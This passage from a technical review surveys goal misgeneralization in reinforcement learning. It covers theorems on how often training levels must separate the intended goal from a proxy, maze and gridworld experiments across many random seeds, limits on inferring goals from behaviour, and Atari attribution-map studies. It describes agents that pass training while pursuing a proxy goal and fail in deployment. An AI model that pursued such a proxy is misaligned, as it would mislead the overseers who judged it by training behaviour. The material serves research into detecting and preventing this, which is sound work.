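A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The shift from training to deployment is dangerous when $\alpha$ is near zero and $\beta$ is near one, because training then almost never penalizes the proxy and deployment almost always does.

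### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximize the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Real training is never perfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues suppose that it may stop at any policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and $\Lambda$ stands for a mix of levels. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

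$$V^R(\pi, \Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi', \Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V^R(\pi, \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi', \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

If distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy can pass training while pursuing the proxy, then lose more than $\beta C$ in deployment. In training, the policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

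The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Here an adversary, which is a program that selects levels, looks for the mix on which the current policy has the most regret, and training tries to make that worst case as small as possible. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable worst case,

$$\max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi, \Lambda) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi', \Lambda) + \varepsilon,$$

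then its deployment return is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$V^R(\pi, \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi', \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon.$$

This holds for any values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix the adversary could choose, including the deployment mix.

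The guarantee weakens if the agent sees only part of the level. Two levels can then look identical but require different actions, which leaves some regret that no policy can remove. This is a reason to be careful with Minigrid's usual seven-by-seven view. Both theorems also assume that the reward function is correct in the rare levels, where designers are least likely to have checked it.

Regret matters here because an adversary that minimized the agent's return would choose mazes where the cheese is out of reach, and nothing can be learned from those mazes. Their regret is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret avoids them.

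### A worked example

Suppose the best possible return in every maze is 1 and a mouse that misses the cheese gets 0. Suppose also that one training level in a hundred is distinguishing ($\alpha = 0.01$), training accepts any policy whose return is within $\varepsilon = 0.02$ of the best, and all deployment levels are distinguishing ($\beta = 1$).

A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets full return in 99 percent of the training levels and nothing in the rest:

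$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99.$$

The best possible average is 1, so the mouse falls short by 0.01 and passes. In deployment it gets 0, so its loss is 1. If $C = 0.9$, all the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the theorem guarantees a loss of more than $\beta C = 0.9$.

Under minimax regret, the adversary would show this mouse only distinguishing levels. The mouse's regret on those levels is 1, fifty times the tolerance, so it fails. Any policy that passes has a deployment return of at least 0.98.

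The example also shows that the size of a mistake matters as well as its frequency. If a proxy-seeking policy loses $L$ on average in a distinguishing level, it falls short by $\alpha L$ in training and $\beta L$ in deployment, provided the distinguishing levels are of the same kind in both. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.05 would catch the mouse in the example, because its shortfall would become 0.05. It would not catch a mouse that went to the corner first, fetched the cheese late and lost only 0.3, because its shortfall would be $0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$.

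The theorem can't predict how many distinguishing levels a real environment needs, because the tolerance $\varepsilon$ stands for wherever a finite training run ends up and isn't a setting that anyone chooses. The theorem also shows only that a misgeneralizing policy could pass, not that training will find one.

### Three gridworlds with an adjustable share

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three gridworlds to measure the effect. In each, a mouse moves around a 13 by 13 board with randomly placed walls.

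- In "cheese in the corner", the proxy is the top left corner, as above.
- In "cheese on a dish", the proxy is a dish. The cheese is on the dish in non-distinguishing levels and somewhere else in distinguishing ones. The agent's input marks the dish in six identical layers and the cheese in only one, to encourage the agent to rely on the dish.
- In "keys and chests", modelled on the earlier game, non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. These labels are approximate, because the best order of collection depends on where everything is.

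They varied $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. Under ordinary training, agents misgeneralized in "cheese in the corner" and "keys and chests" until about 10 percent of training levels were distinguishing. In "cheese on a dish", 1 percent was enough to prevent misgeneralization. In CoinRun, 2 percent was enough, the smallest nonzero share Langosco and colleagues tried. The low threshold for the dish is surprising, given how strongly the input favoured it. It is possibly low because touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first can never fetch the cheese, whereas a mouse that visits the corner still can.

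A low score on distinguishing levels could also come from incompetence, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two more checks. The agents scored well on non-distinguishing levels, except in "keys and chests" when they had never trained on any. On distinguishing levels, the agents also earned a high proxy return exactly where their true return was low. The proxy is harder to define in "keys and chests", so the measure there was the number of keys the mouse was carrying, of which it could use at most three.

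Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two approximations of minimax regret. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, samples levels from the training mix, keeps those with the highest regret and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls, for example, but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. Both methods require a measure of regret, which the researchers obtained in two ways. An "oracle" calculated the best possible return exactly, while an estimator used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

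In "cheese in the corner", every regret-based method generalized correctly when 1 percent of training levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed 10 percent. ACCEL with the oracle was the most robust, and did well in all three gridworlds at every positive $\alpha$ tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. Level replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest of the regret-based methods. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through 122 positions in a single maze, some of the trained agents still had blind spots where they failed to collect it.

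At $\alpha = 0$, the methods in the main experiments had no distinguishing levels to find. A variant of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese freely created such levels itself and prevented misgeneralization. This works without specifying the proxy for the adversary, but it requires someone to make the cheese's position editable.

In "keys and chests", ACCEL worked with exact regret but failed when it had to estimate regret, doing worse than ordinary training. The levels that distinguish the two goals there have only three chests, so an agent with the wrong priorities is unlikely to get a high return by luck. Suppose a level is worth almost 3, but the agent has never got more than 1 and still gets 1. The true regret is almost 2, but the estimate is 0. The estimator therefore missed the levels the agent most needed to train on, and ACCEL's extra flexibility seems to have made the problem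 worse.

The oracle was feasible because the boards are small. For a single piece of cheese at distance $d$, the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, and a standard algorithm finds the shortest path. For keys and chests, the program measured the distances between all objects and tried all 21,600 useful orders of collection. A run on the cheese gridworlds took about 40 minutes on one A100 processor with ordinary training and 80 minutes with the regret-based methods.

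### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew both goals from the start, but a researcher who has only a trained agent must infer the reward from its behaviour, a problem known as inverse reinforcement learning. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why more than one reward can explain the same behaviour.

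The first kind of ambiguity is called representational. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to every state, never changes what an optimal agent does, so no experiment can detect the change. A reward that is the same in every state is also consistent with any behaviour. Apart from that trivial case, this kind of ambiguity is harmless, because the reward functions differ only by a scale factor and a constant.

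The second kind is experimental. It arises because two different goals can lead to the same behaviour in the environments tested so far. In their example, an agent on a small grid always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square $y$ that lies on some of those paths. Moving the walls shows that $y$ matters too. In another layout, the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away, which shows roughly how it weighs the two rewards. Langosco and colleagues connect goal misgeneralization to this second kind, because the agent doesn't meet situations that separate the two goals until test time.

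Experimental ambiguity can be removed in principle. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely rewire an environment of $d$ states can recover the reward to within $\varepsilon$ using a number of experiments that grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. They also tested the more realistic case of an experimenter who can only build walls on a 10 by 10 grid. With rewards of up to 10, the best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. However, their proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same reward in every environment. A trained network may act suboptimally in an unfamiliar maze, or pursue a different goal there.

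The limits are stricter when an observer can't run new experiments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume an agent that maximizes its expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that has learned correctly what its actions do in training. They ask what an observer who has seen all its training behaviour can predict elsewhere. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure varies. They construct two internal models that agree on every outcome in training. Suppose another drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at the higher value. Under the first model, A now has a success rate of 80 percent and B has 20 percent. Under the second, B has 80 percent and A has 40 percent. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so they can't predict which treatment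 it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one action after a known change of this kind. Watching the agent in several environments tightens the bounds. If observers know which variables will change but not how, they cannot rule out any action.

All this assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues show that if the agent has internalized a proxy and the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, the observer can't infer from the agent's behaviour what it will do elsewhere. Partial knowledge of that relationship allows some inference. In the medical example, utilities run from 0 to 1, so by the AI's own estimate one treatment can be worse than the other by at most 1. An observer who knows the utility can prove that the first treatment is worse by no more than 0.4.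 If the observer knows only that the proxy agrees with at least 90 percent of the successes, the limit rises to 0.64. With no known link, the limit is 1, so the observer has learned nothing from the behaviour.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call this situation "goal-environment ambiguity" in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which studies whether training can make an AI report its beliefs honestly. A training environment has this ambiguity if two goals have exactly the same optimal policies under all the conditions used in training. They prove that if the goals diverge substantially under other conditions, and the training method does not favour some agents that are fully capable in training over others, it may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. This resembles the case $\alpha = 0$ in the earlier theorem, and it too shows that misgeneralization is possible without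 showing how likely it is. A method that favoured some of these agents on other grounds could avoid the result, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide the feedback for this.

### What a researcher has to control

These results point to three requirements for an environment. First, researchers must know both goals and write them as functions that a program can evaluate. Otherwise they can't label the levels or measure how well an agent pursues the proxy. Second, the share of distinguishing levels must be adjustable down to very small values, which requires a program that generates levels of either kind on demand. In a fixed set of 100,000 training levels, an $\alpha$ of 0.00001 is a single distinguishing level. Third, optimal behaviour should be computable, so that researchers can tell levels the agent failed from levels that can't be solved.

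Gridworlds can provide all three. The Procgen games provide the first two once someone modifies the level generator, as Langosco and colleagues did. Whether they provide the third depends on the game. Maze and the keys game use grids, so path-finding algorithms should at least closely approximate the best return. CoinRun has jumps and moving enemies, so the practical reference is an agent trained with the coin in random places.

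In Atari games a researcher first has to find a proxy, and in continuous control usually has to add one. The researcher can then mix altered levels into training in any proportion, but generally can't calculate the best possible return exactly in either kind of environment. Researchers usually substitute the best score any agent has reached so far, and a similar substitute misled ACCEL in "keys and chests".

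## Retraining the same agent many times

The theorems show that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal, but not how often it does. A single training run yields only one of the networks the same procedure could have produced, so researchers measure the frequency by repeating the training and changing only the random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the network's initial weights and, in many environments, the levels it trains on.

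Running more test episodes on one trained network measures its behaviour more precisely but gives no information about networks trained from other seeds. If ten seeds all lead to the same behaviour, as they did in CoinRun, up to about a quarter of all runs could still turn out differently, at the 95 percent confidence level. A trait that occurs in one run in 500 has a 2 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten runs, 18 percent in 100 and 64 percent in 512.

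Image classifiers provided early evidence that this matters. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues trained 15 copies of the Inception network that differed only in their seeds and reached almost identical accuracy. They showed each copy an object along with two others, one matching its shape and one its colour. The copies chose the shape match 63 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between copies, and accuracy did not predict which copies favoured shape. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that networks with equal scores on ordinary tests can also differ substantially on corrupted images because of the seed alone.

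### A yellow gem or a red line

In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so that position could not serve as a proxy for the goal. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, where it had to choose between the colour and the shape of its training goal. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases, not counting those where it had to cross the red line first. This looked like a preference for colour over shape, and it is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines.

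*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reran the original code and found problems with the images. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a version reduced to 64 by 64. The mazes have up to 25 squares on a side, so a square can shrink to two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the reduction erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20 percent. The yellow line and the yellow gem were also different shades, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

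An agent that goes to the gem because it can't see the line hasn't shown a preference, so the 89 percent doesn't measure how strongly the agent favoured colour. The flaw may also have affected what the agent learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that an agent whose goal is often invisible might learn a search routine, such as following the left wall.

They rebuilt the task with 5 by 5 mazes, objects in pure colours and no dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. This cut a training run from 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, so a thousand runs take about four weeks on one GPU instead of four and a half years. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes.

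The measure of competence was the number of steps an agent took to reach either object. Trained agents took about 4 steps, and an agent moving at random took 96. The measure of preference was the share of levels in which the agent reached a given object first. Agents walking to a line stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so a share of 80 percent counted as full preference.

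### Colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line on textured backgrounds. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several equally competent agents had no preference. When the choice was between the gem and a green line, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem, even though the agents differed only in their seed.

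Their proposed explanation starts from how computers store images, with separate channels for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and earn the same reward in each case. An agent that relies on the red channel will miss a green line and go to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that chose the green line were relying on the green channel. That can't be the full explanation, because a pure green line and a pure yellow gem are equally bright in that channel. These agents must also have been responding to something else, possibly shape.

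The background textures are not evenly coloured, which may have made some channels more useful than others. With plain black backgrounds, a new set of 100 agents treated red and green lines much more alike. Given a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

This let Ramanauskas and Şimşek test the channel explanation. An agent that prefers a green line to a red one is probably using the green channel, so it should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. A linear regression across the 100 agents supported this prediction, with the choice between the two lines accounting for 56 percent of the variation between agents in the gem-or-line test ($R^2 = 0.56$). Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of channel.

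The rest of the variation is unexplained. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. Another 100 agents were trained with a pure red line on a black background, so the line was visible only in the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization, but when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. They say they do not know why.

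### Rare seeds and early checkpoints

Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for unusual agents by training 512 on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and testing each on 11 pairs of objects with 1,000 levels per pair. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single-channel colour. Agent-2505 was competent in every test and had no colour preference.

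Searching this many measurements will always turn up something odd. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the margins were so small that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed this to chance. Chance can't explain the clearest cases, because with 1,000 levels the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. It is much less certain how common such agents are, because one case in 512 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

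The result also depends on when training stops. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified "cheese in the corner" gridworld with only 14,520 possible states, which made it possible to calculate an agent's regret exactly throughout training. In one setting, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner but passed through the cheese when it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed nearly flat within each stage and dropped sharply between stages. A researcher who stopped training during one of the early stages would have found a corner-seeking agent, even though longer training in the same environment produced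 a cheese-seeking one.

### One goal after another

Brown and Young studied how an agent's goals depend on the order of its training. In addition to the 108 maze agents described earlier, they trained 190 with distractor objects that had no effect on reward. They tested every agent on the same 276 pairs of objects. The 89.73 percent accuracy in predicting held-out choices is an average over all 298 agents and excludes near ties, where the agent reached the two objects almost equally often.

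In these mazes, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, the opposite of the original result, but this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects. Of the trained features, the cross shape had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

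Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the new feature gained little. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists have seen the same effect in animals and call it blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound later paired with the light.

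### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's choices from its training history without using the agent's network.

1. A list $\phi$ describes each object by its colour and shape, out of ten possible features.
2. Ten hidden numbers, $w$, stand for what the agent has learned. The value of an object is $v = \phi \cdot S w$. The matrix $S$ is the same for every agent and sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
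3. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability that the agent reaches $a$ is
$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1},$$
where the 1 stands for reaching neither object.
4. To simulate a stage of training, the model adjusts $w$ in 100 small steps that increase $p + \tau h(p)$. Here $p$ is the probability of reaching the training goal, $h(p)$ measures how random the choice is, and $\tau$ sets how much randomness remains.
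5. A second stage starts from the $w$ that the first stage produced.
6. An outer loop compares the predictions with the agents' real choices and adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to reduce the error. These are 57 numbers in all, shared by all 298 agents.

If there is no distractor and the simulated training runs to completion, it stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. A stage with goal $g$ then has the effect

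$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi_g .$$

The fraction contains the shortfall, which is the difference between the value the goal needs and the value it already has. The agent learns more when the shortfall is larger.

In an invented example, every feature is equally easy to learn and starts with a value of 0, and training stops when the values of the goal's features add up to 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. When training switches to a red cross, the new goal already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Red and cross share the remaining 0.5 equally, so red ends at 0.75 and cross at 0.25, while diamond stays at 0.5. The example reproduces persistence, because diamond keeps its value, and blocking, because cross would have reached 0.5 if the agent had trained on the red cross alone. Order matters here because the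 two goals share a feature. With the stages reversed, cross would end at 0.5 and diamond at 0.25. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, every feature would end at 0.5 in either order.

The fitted matrix $S$ also accounts for the difference between the two red objects. In the model, training on a red cross gives the cross shape about twice as much value as the color red, while training on a red diamond gives red somewhat more value than the diamond shape.

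The table compares the model with simpler alternatives. The scores are KL divergences, which measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Tested on held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |
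| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Uses all goals but ignores their order | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |

A model that gives each object a single score per agent can do no better than 0.092 on the full data, and it would need 7,152 separately fitted numbers to reach that. Latent policy gradients achieve nearly four-fifths of the possible improvement over guessing with 57 fitted numbers. When fitted to all agents, the model correctly identified which object the agent reached more often in 88 percent of clear-cut pairs. This fell to 79 percent when Brown and Young excluded the episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

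Ignoring the first goal makes the predictions much worse, which is strong evidence for persistence. Order effects are real but explain little of the overall variation, since ignoring order makes almost no difference on held-out histories. Modelling order helps most clearly in the last column, where the model had never seen a two-stage agent.

### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

The two maze studies differ in so many ways that their results don't directly conflict. Langosco and colleagues used a single pair of test objects, and the line was often invisible. Brown and Young drew every object at 16 by 16 pixels in an image that the agent received at full size, so no shape disappeared. Their red, green and blue each used one channel, whereas the yellow in the original study used two and shared one of them with the red line. The original agents had 15 convolutional layers and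 trained for 200 million steps against textured backgrounds. Brown and Young's had three convolutional layers and trained for 3 million steps per stage against plain backgrounds. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't known which of them reversed the result.

The choice of objects alone could change the conclusion. If Brown and Young had tested only agents trained on red diamonds, they would have concluded that colour matters more. In research on image classifiers, Ritter and colleagues measured a shape preference of 68 percent for one network on photographs with varied backgrounds and 97 percent on photographs with white ones. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that the size and position of the objects also change the measured preference. Even an untrained network seemed to favour shape when the matching shapes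 were in exactly the same position, but that preference fell to chance when they weren't. A claim that agents prefer colour or shape therefore has to specify the objects, the background and the image size.

In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes and in Brown and Young's, many agents consistently preferred some objects to others, although the reward had not determined which. They did so with both ways of drawing the objects and across hundreds of training runs. But agents did not always pursue unfamiliar objects competently. Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still reached an object quickly when they had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, but some lost competence with other colours or backgrounds, and Brown and Young's agents typically did not pursue most of the objects. The claim that maze agents prefer colour to shape did not hold up when researchers changed the images or the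 seeds.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so any single agent's preferences could be a quirk like those of Agent-439. But their evidence for persistence is an average over dozens of training histories with different colours and shapes, so a seed effect is an unlikely explanation. However, all of those agents had the same type of network, training algorithm and way of drawing objects, so the result has not yet been tested with a different encoding.

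### Retraining language models

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that large models also have outlier seeds but thought it infeasible to run experiments like theirs on frontier models. Researchers have since repeated the full training of language models, but only small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) analysed 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and went no larger because of the cost. Overall accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two outliers among the ten 410-million-parameter models, but models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions. The largest repeatedly trained models that van der Wal and colleagues mention are a set of ten with 7 billion parameters each, whose intermediate checkpoints are not public.

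Randomizing only part of a trained model takes less compute than retraining all of it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the final attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter model with 80 seeds, then continued training on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. When these questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the models split into two groups, one that learned to answer in the required format and one that scored near zero. A model three times as large learned the format with every seed. This method can't reveal variation that arises earlier in training, because all 80 copies start with the same lower layers.

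Another option is to repeat only the fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned with three seeds to change its response style. Stereotyped answers increased with every seed, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, but the largest increase was more than twice the smallest. Surface details of the data can matter too, as the image encoding did in the mazes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines reports that narrow fine-tuning can make a language model misbehave broadly, and finds the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

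It is unclear whether seeds matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike in their next-word predictions late in training, while the smallest never did. But agreement on ordinary text doesn't guarantee agreement in unfamiliar situations, where goal misgeneralization appears. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, seeds still changed the stress-test results of large image models.

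The evidence on training order is also mixed. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters learned English less well if they had spent the first half of training on code, mathematics or another language. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, found that data order had less effect on training stability in larger models. Neither study measured which goals the models pursued. Testing whether early goals persist in a frontier model, as they did in the mazes, would require training it from scratch several times with its stages in different orders, which is far too expensive to do routinely.

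## Attribution maps in Atari and CoinRun

Researchers have used attribution maps to find out what an agent's network responds to in the image, because counting which object the agent reaches first does not show this. In Atari games and CoinRun, they could also test conclusions drawn from the maps by changing the game, and several of the best-known conclusions did not hold.

### Computing a perturbation map

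In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) found gradient-based maps hard to read and instead measured the effect of blurring a small patch. For a frame $I_t$, the method has four steps.

1. Blur the whole frame to get $A_t$.
2. Pick a point $(i,j)$ and mix the blurred frame into the original around it. The mask $M_{ij}$ is close to 1 at that point and fades out over several pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel:
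$$\Phi_{ij} = I_t + M_{ij} \odot (A_t - I_t).$$
3. Run the network on the altered frame, leaving all earlier frames as they were. Compare its action scores $\pi'_u$ with the scores $\pi_u$ it gives for the original frame:
$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u - \pi'_u \rVert^2.$$
4. Repeat for points five pixels apart and colour the screen by the results.

For an 80 by 80 image, this takes 256 altered frames per map. Using the value estimate instead of the action scores gives a map for the critic. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because it makes the position of an object such as a ball less certain without adding anything new to the image, whereas a grey square would add edges.

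The number $S$ measures the size of a change but not its direction or consequences. In an invented example, an agent's scores for "up", "down" and "stay" are 2, 0 and 0. If blurring one patch changes them to 1, 1 and 0, then $S = 1$, and "up" and "down" become equally likely. If blurring another patch raises all three scores by 1, then $S = 1.5$, so that patch would be brighter on the map. But blurring it doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

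### From a map to a claim

Greydanus and colleagues gave their agents memory and trained each one for 40 million frames. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the ball was approaching, the attribution map was bright around the agent's paddle and dark almost everywhere else, including at the ball. They reasoned that the agent needs little information from each new frame because the ball and the opponent follow fixed rules. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent.

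In Pong, a dark patch at the ball is weak evidence that the ball doesn't matter to the agent, because the method blurs only the latest frame and an agent with memory can work out the ball's path from earlier ones. A bright patch can also mislead. Just after the winning shot, the map centred on the ball, although Greydanus and colleagues say that neither paddle could affect the point by then.

The researchers also tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed which action an expert agent would choose, and trained one set of agents to copy the expert with these hints available. Control agents saw random hints. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but their maps differed clearly in all three games. In a survey of 31 students, the share who correctly picked the control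 agent as the more robust Breakout player rose from 35.5 to 58.1 percent once they saw the maps.

This is good evidence that the maps can reveal a shortcut that relies on a separate part of the screen, where an agent playing as intended would have no reason to look. It doesn't show that they can reveal a shortcut based on an object that such an agent would also watch.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to clear a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel at one side, and the ball then bounces around behind the wall, scoring quickly. Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic's attribution map highlighted the far left of the wall when tunnelling began. Maps like this seem to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels.

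Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested that claim using ToyBox, a reimplementation of some Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. If an agent recognizes tunnels, its attribution map should be about equally bright around a tunnel wherever the tunnel is. They mirrored the brick pattern from left to right, and in a second test mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The bright region did not move with the tunnel in either test.

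The result refutes the general claim for their agent. The agent could still aim at tunnels on the side where it usually digs them, since it may seldom have encountered one on the other side. The experiment also tested the attribution map, not where the agent sends the ball.

Atrey and colleagues' broader point is that it matters what kind of change a researcher makes. Blurring a patch produces an image the game could never draw, and a network's response to it may have little to do with how the network plays. Mirroring the bricks produces a legitimate state of the game and keeps the tunnel, which is the feature of interest. A third kind of change alters more than the researcher intended. For example, moving the player's character also changes its distance from everything else.

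Atrey and colleagues also reviewed 11 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims based on such maps. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. They recommend using maps to generate hypotheses and stating each one in three parts: which objects are salient, what this implies the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then test the hypothesis by changing the objects and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected.

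### The opponent's paddle

The discovery that Pong agents rely on their opponent came from an agent whose decisions people can read directly. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoBots, agents that work from a list of the objects on the screen. SCoBots calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, then choose an action with a decision tree. A researcher can trace any move through the tree to see which comparisons led to it.

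In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99 percent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

Two altered games tested whether ordinary image-based agents do the same. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In the other, the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stops moving after returning the ball, so its height no longer reveals where the ball is going. With the invisible opponent, both the image-based agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play. Yet the importance maps for the image-based agents had highlighted all three moving objects, as one would expect of an agent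 that watches the ball in order to hit it.

Those maps could accurately show which regions affect the output and still mislead, because they don't show what the network uses each region for. They also look quite different from Greydanus and colleagues' map of the same game, which was dark at the ball. The reason for the difference is unclear because the agents, training algorithms and mapping methods all differ.

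Delfosse and colleagues fixed the SCoBot by deleting the opponent from its list of objects. The agent could then play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. This fix isn't available for a network that receives raw pixels, because its input has no list of objects to edit.

### Thirty-two altered games

HackAtari edits a game's working memory while it runs, which made it possible to repeat this kind of test on a larger scale. To create the lazy opponent, the program reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the paddle stays still. Other edits, such as loading a different maze, apply only when a level starts. The first release had 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025, Blüml and colleagues had more than 224 variations of over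 33 games.

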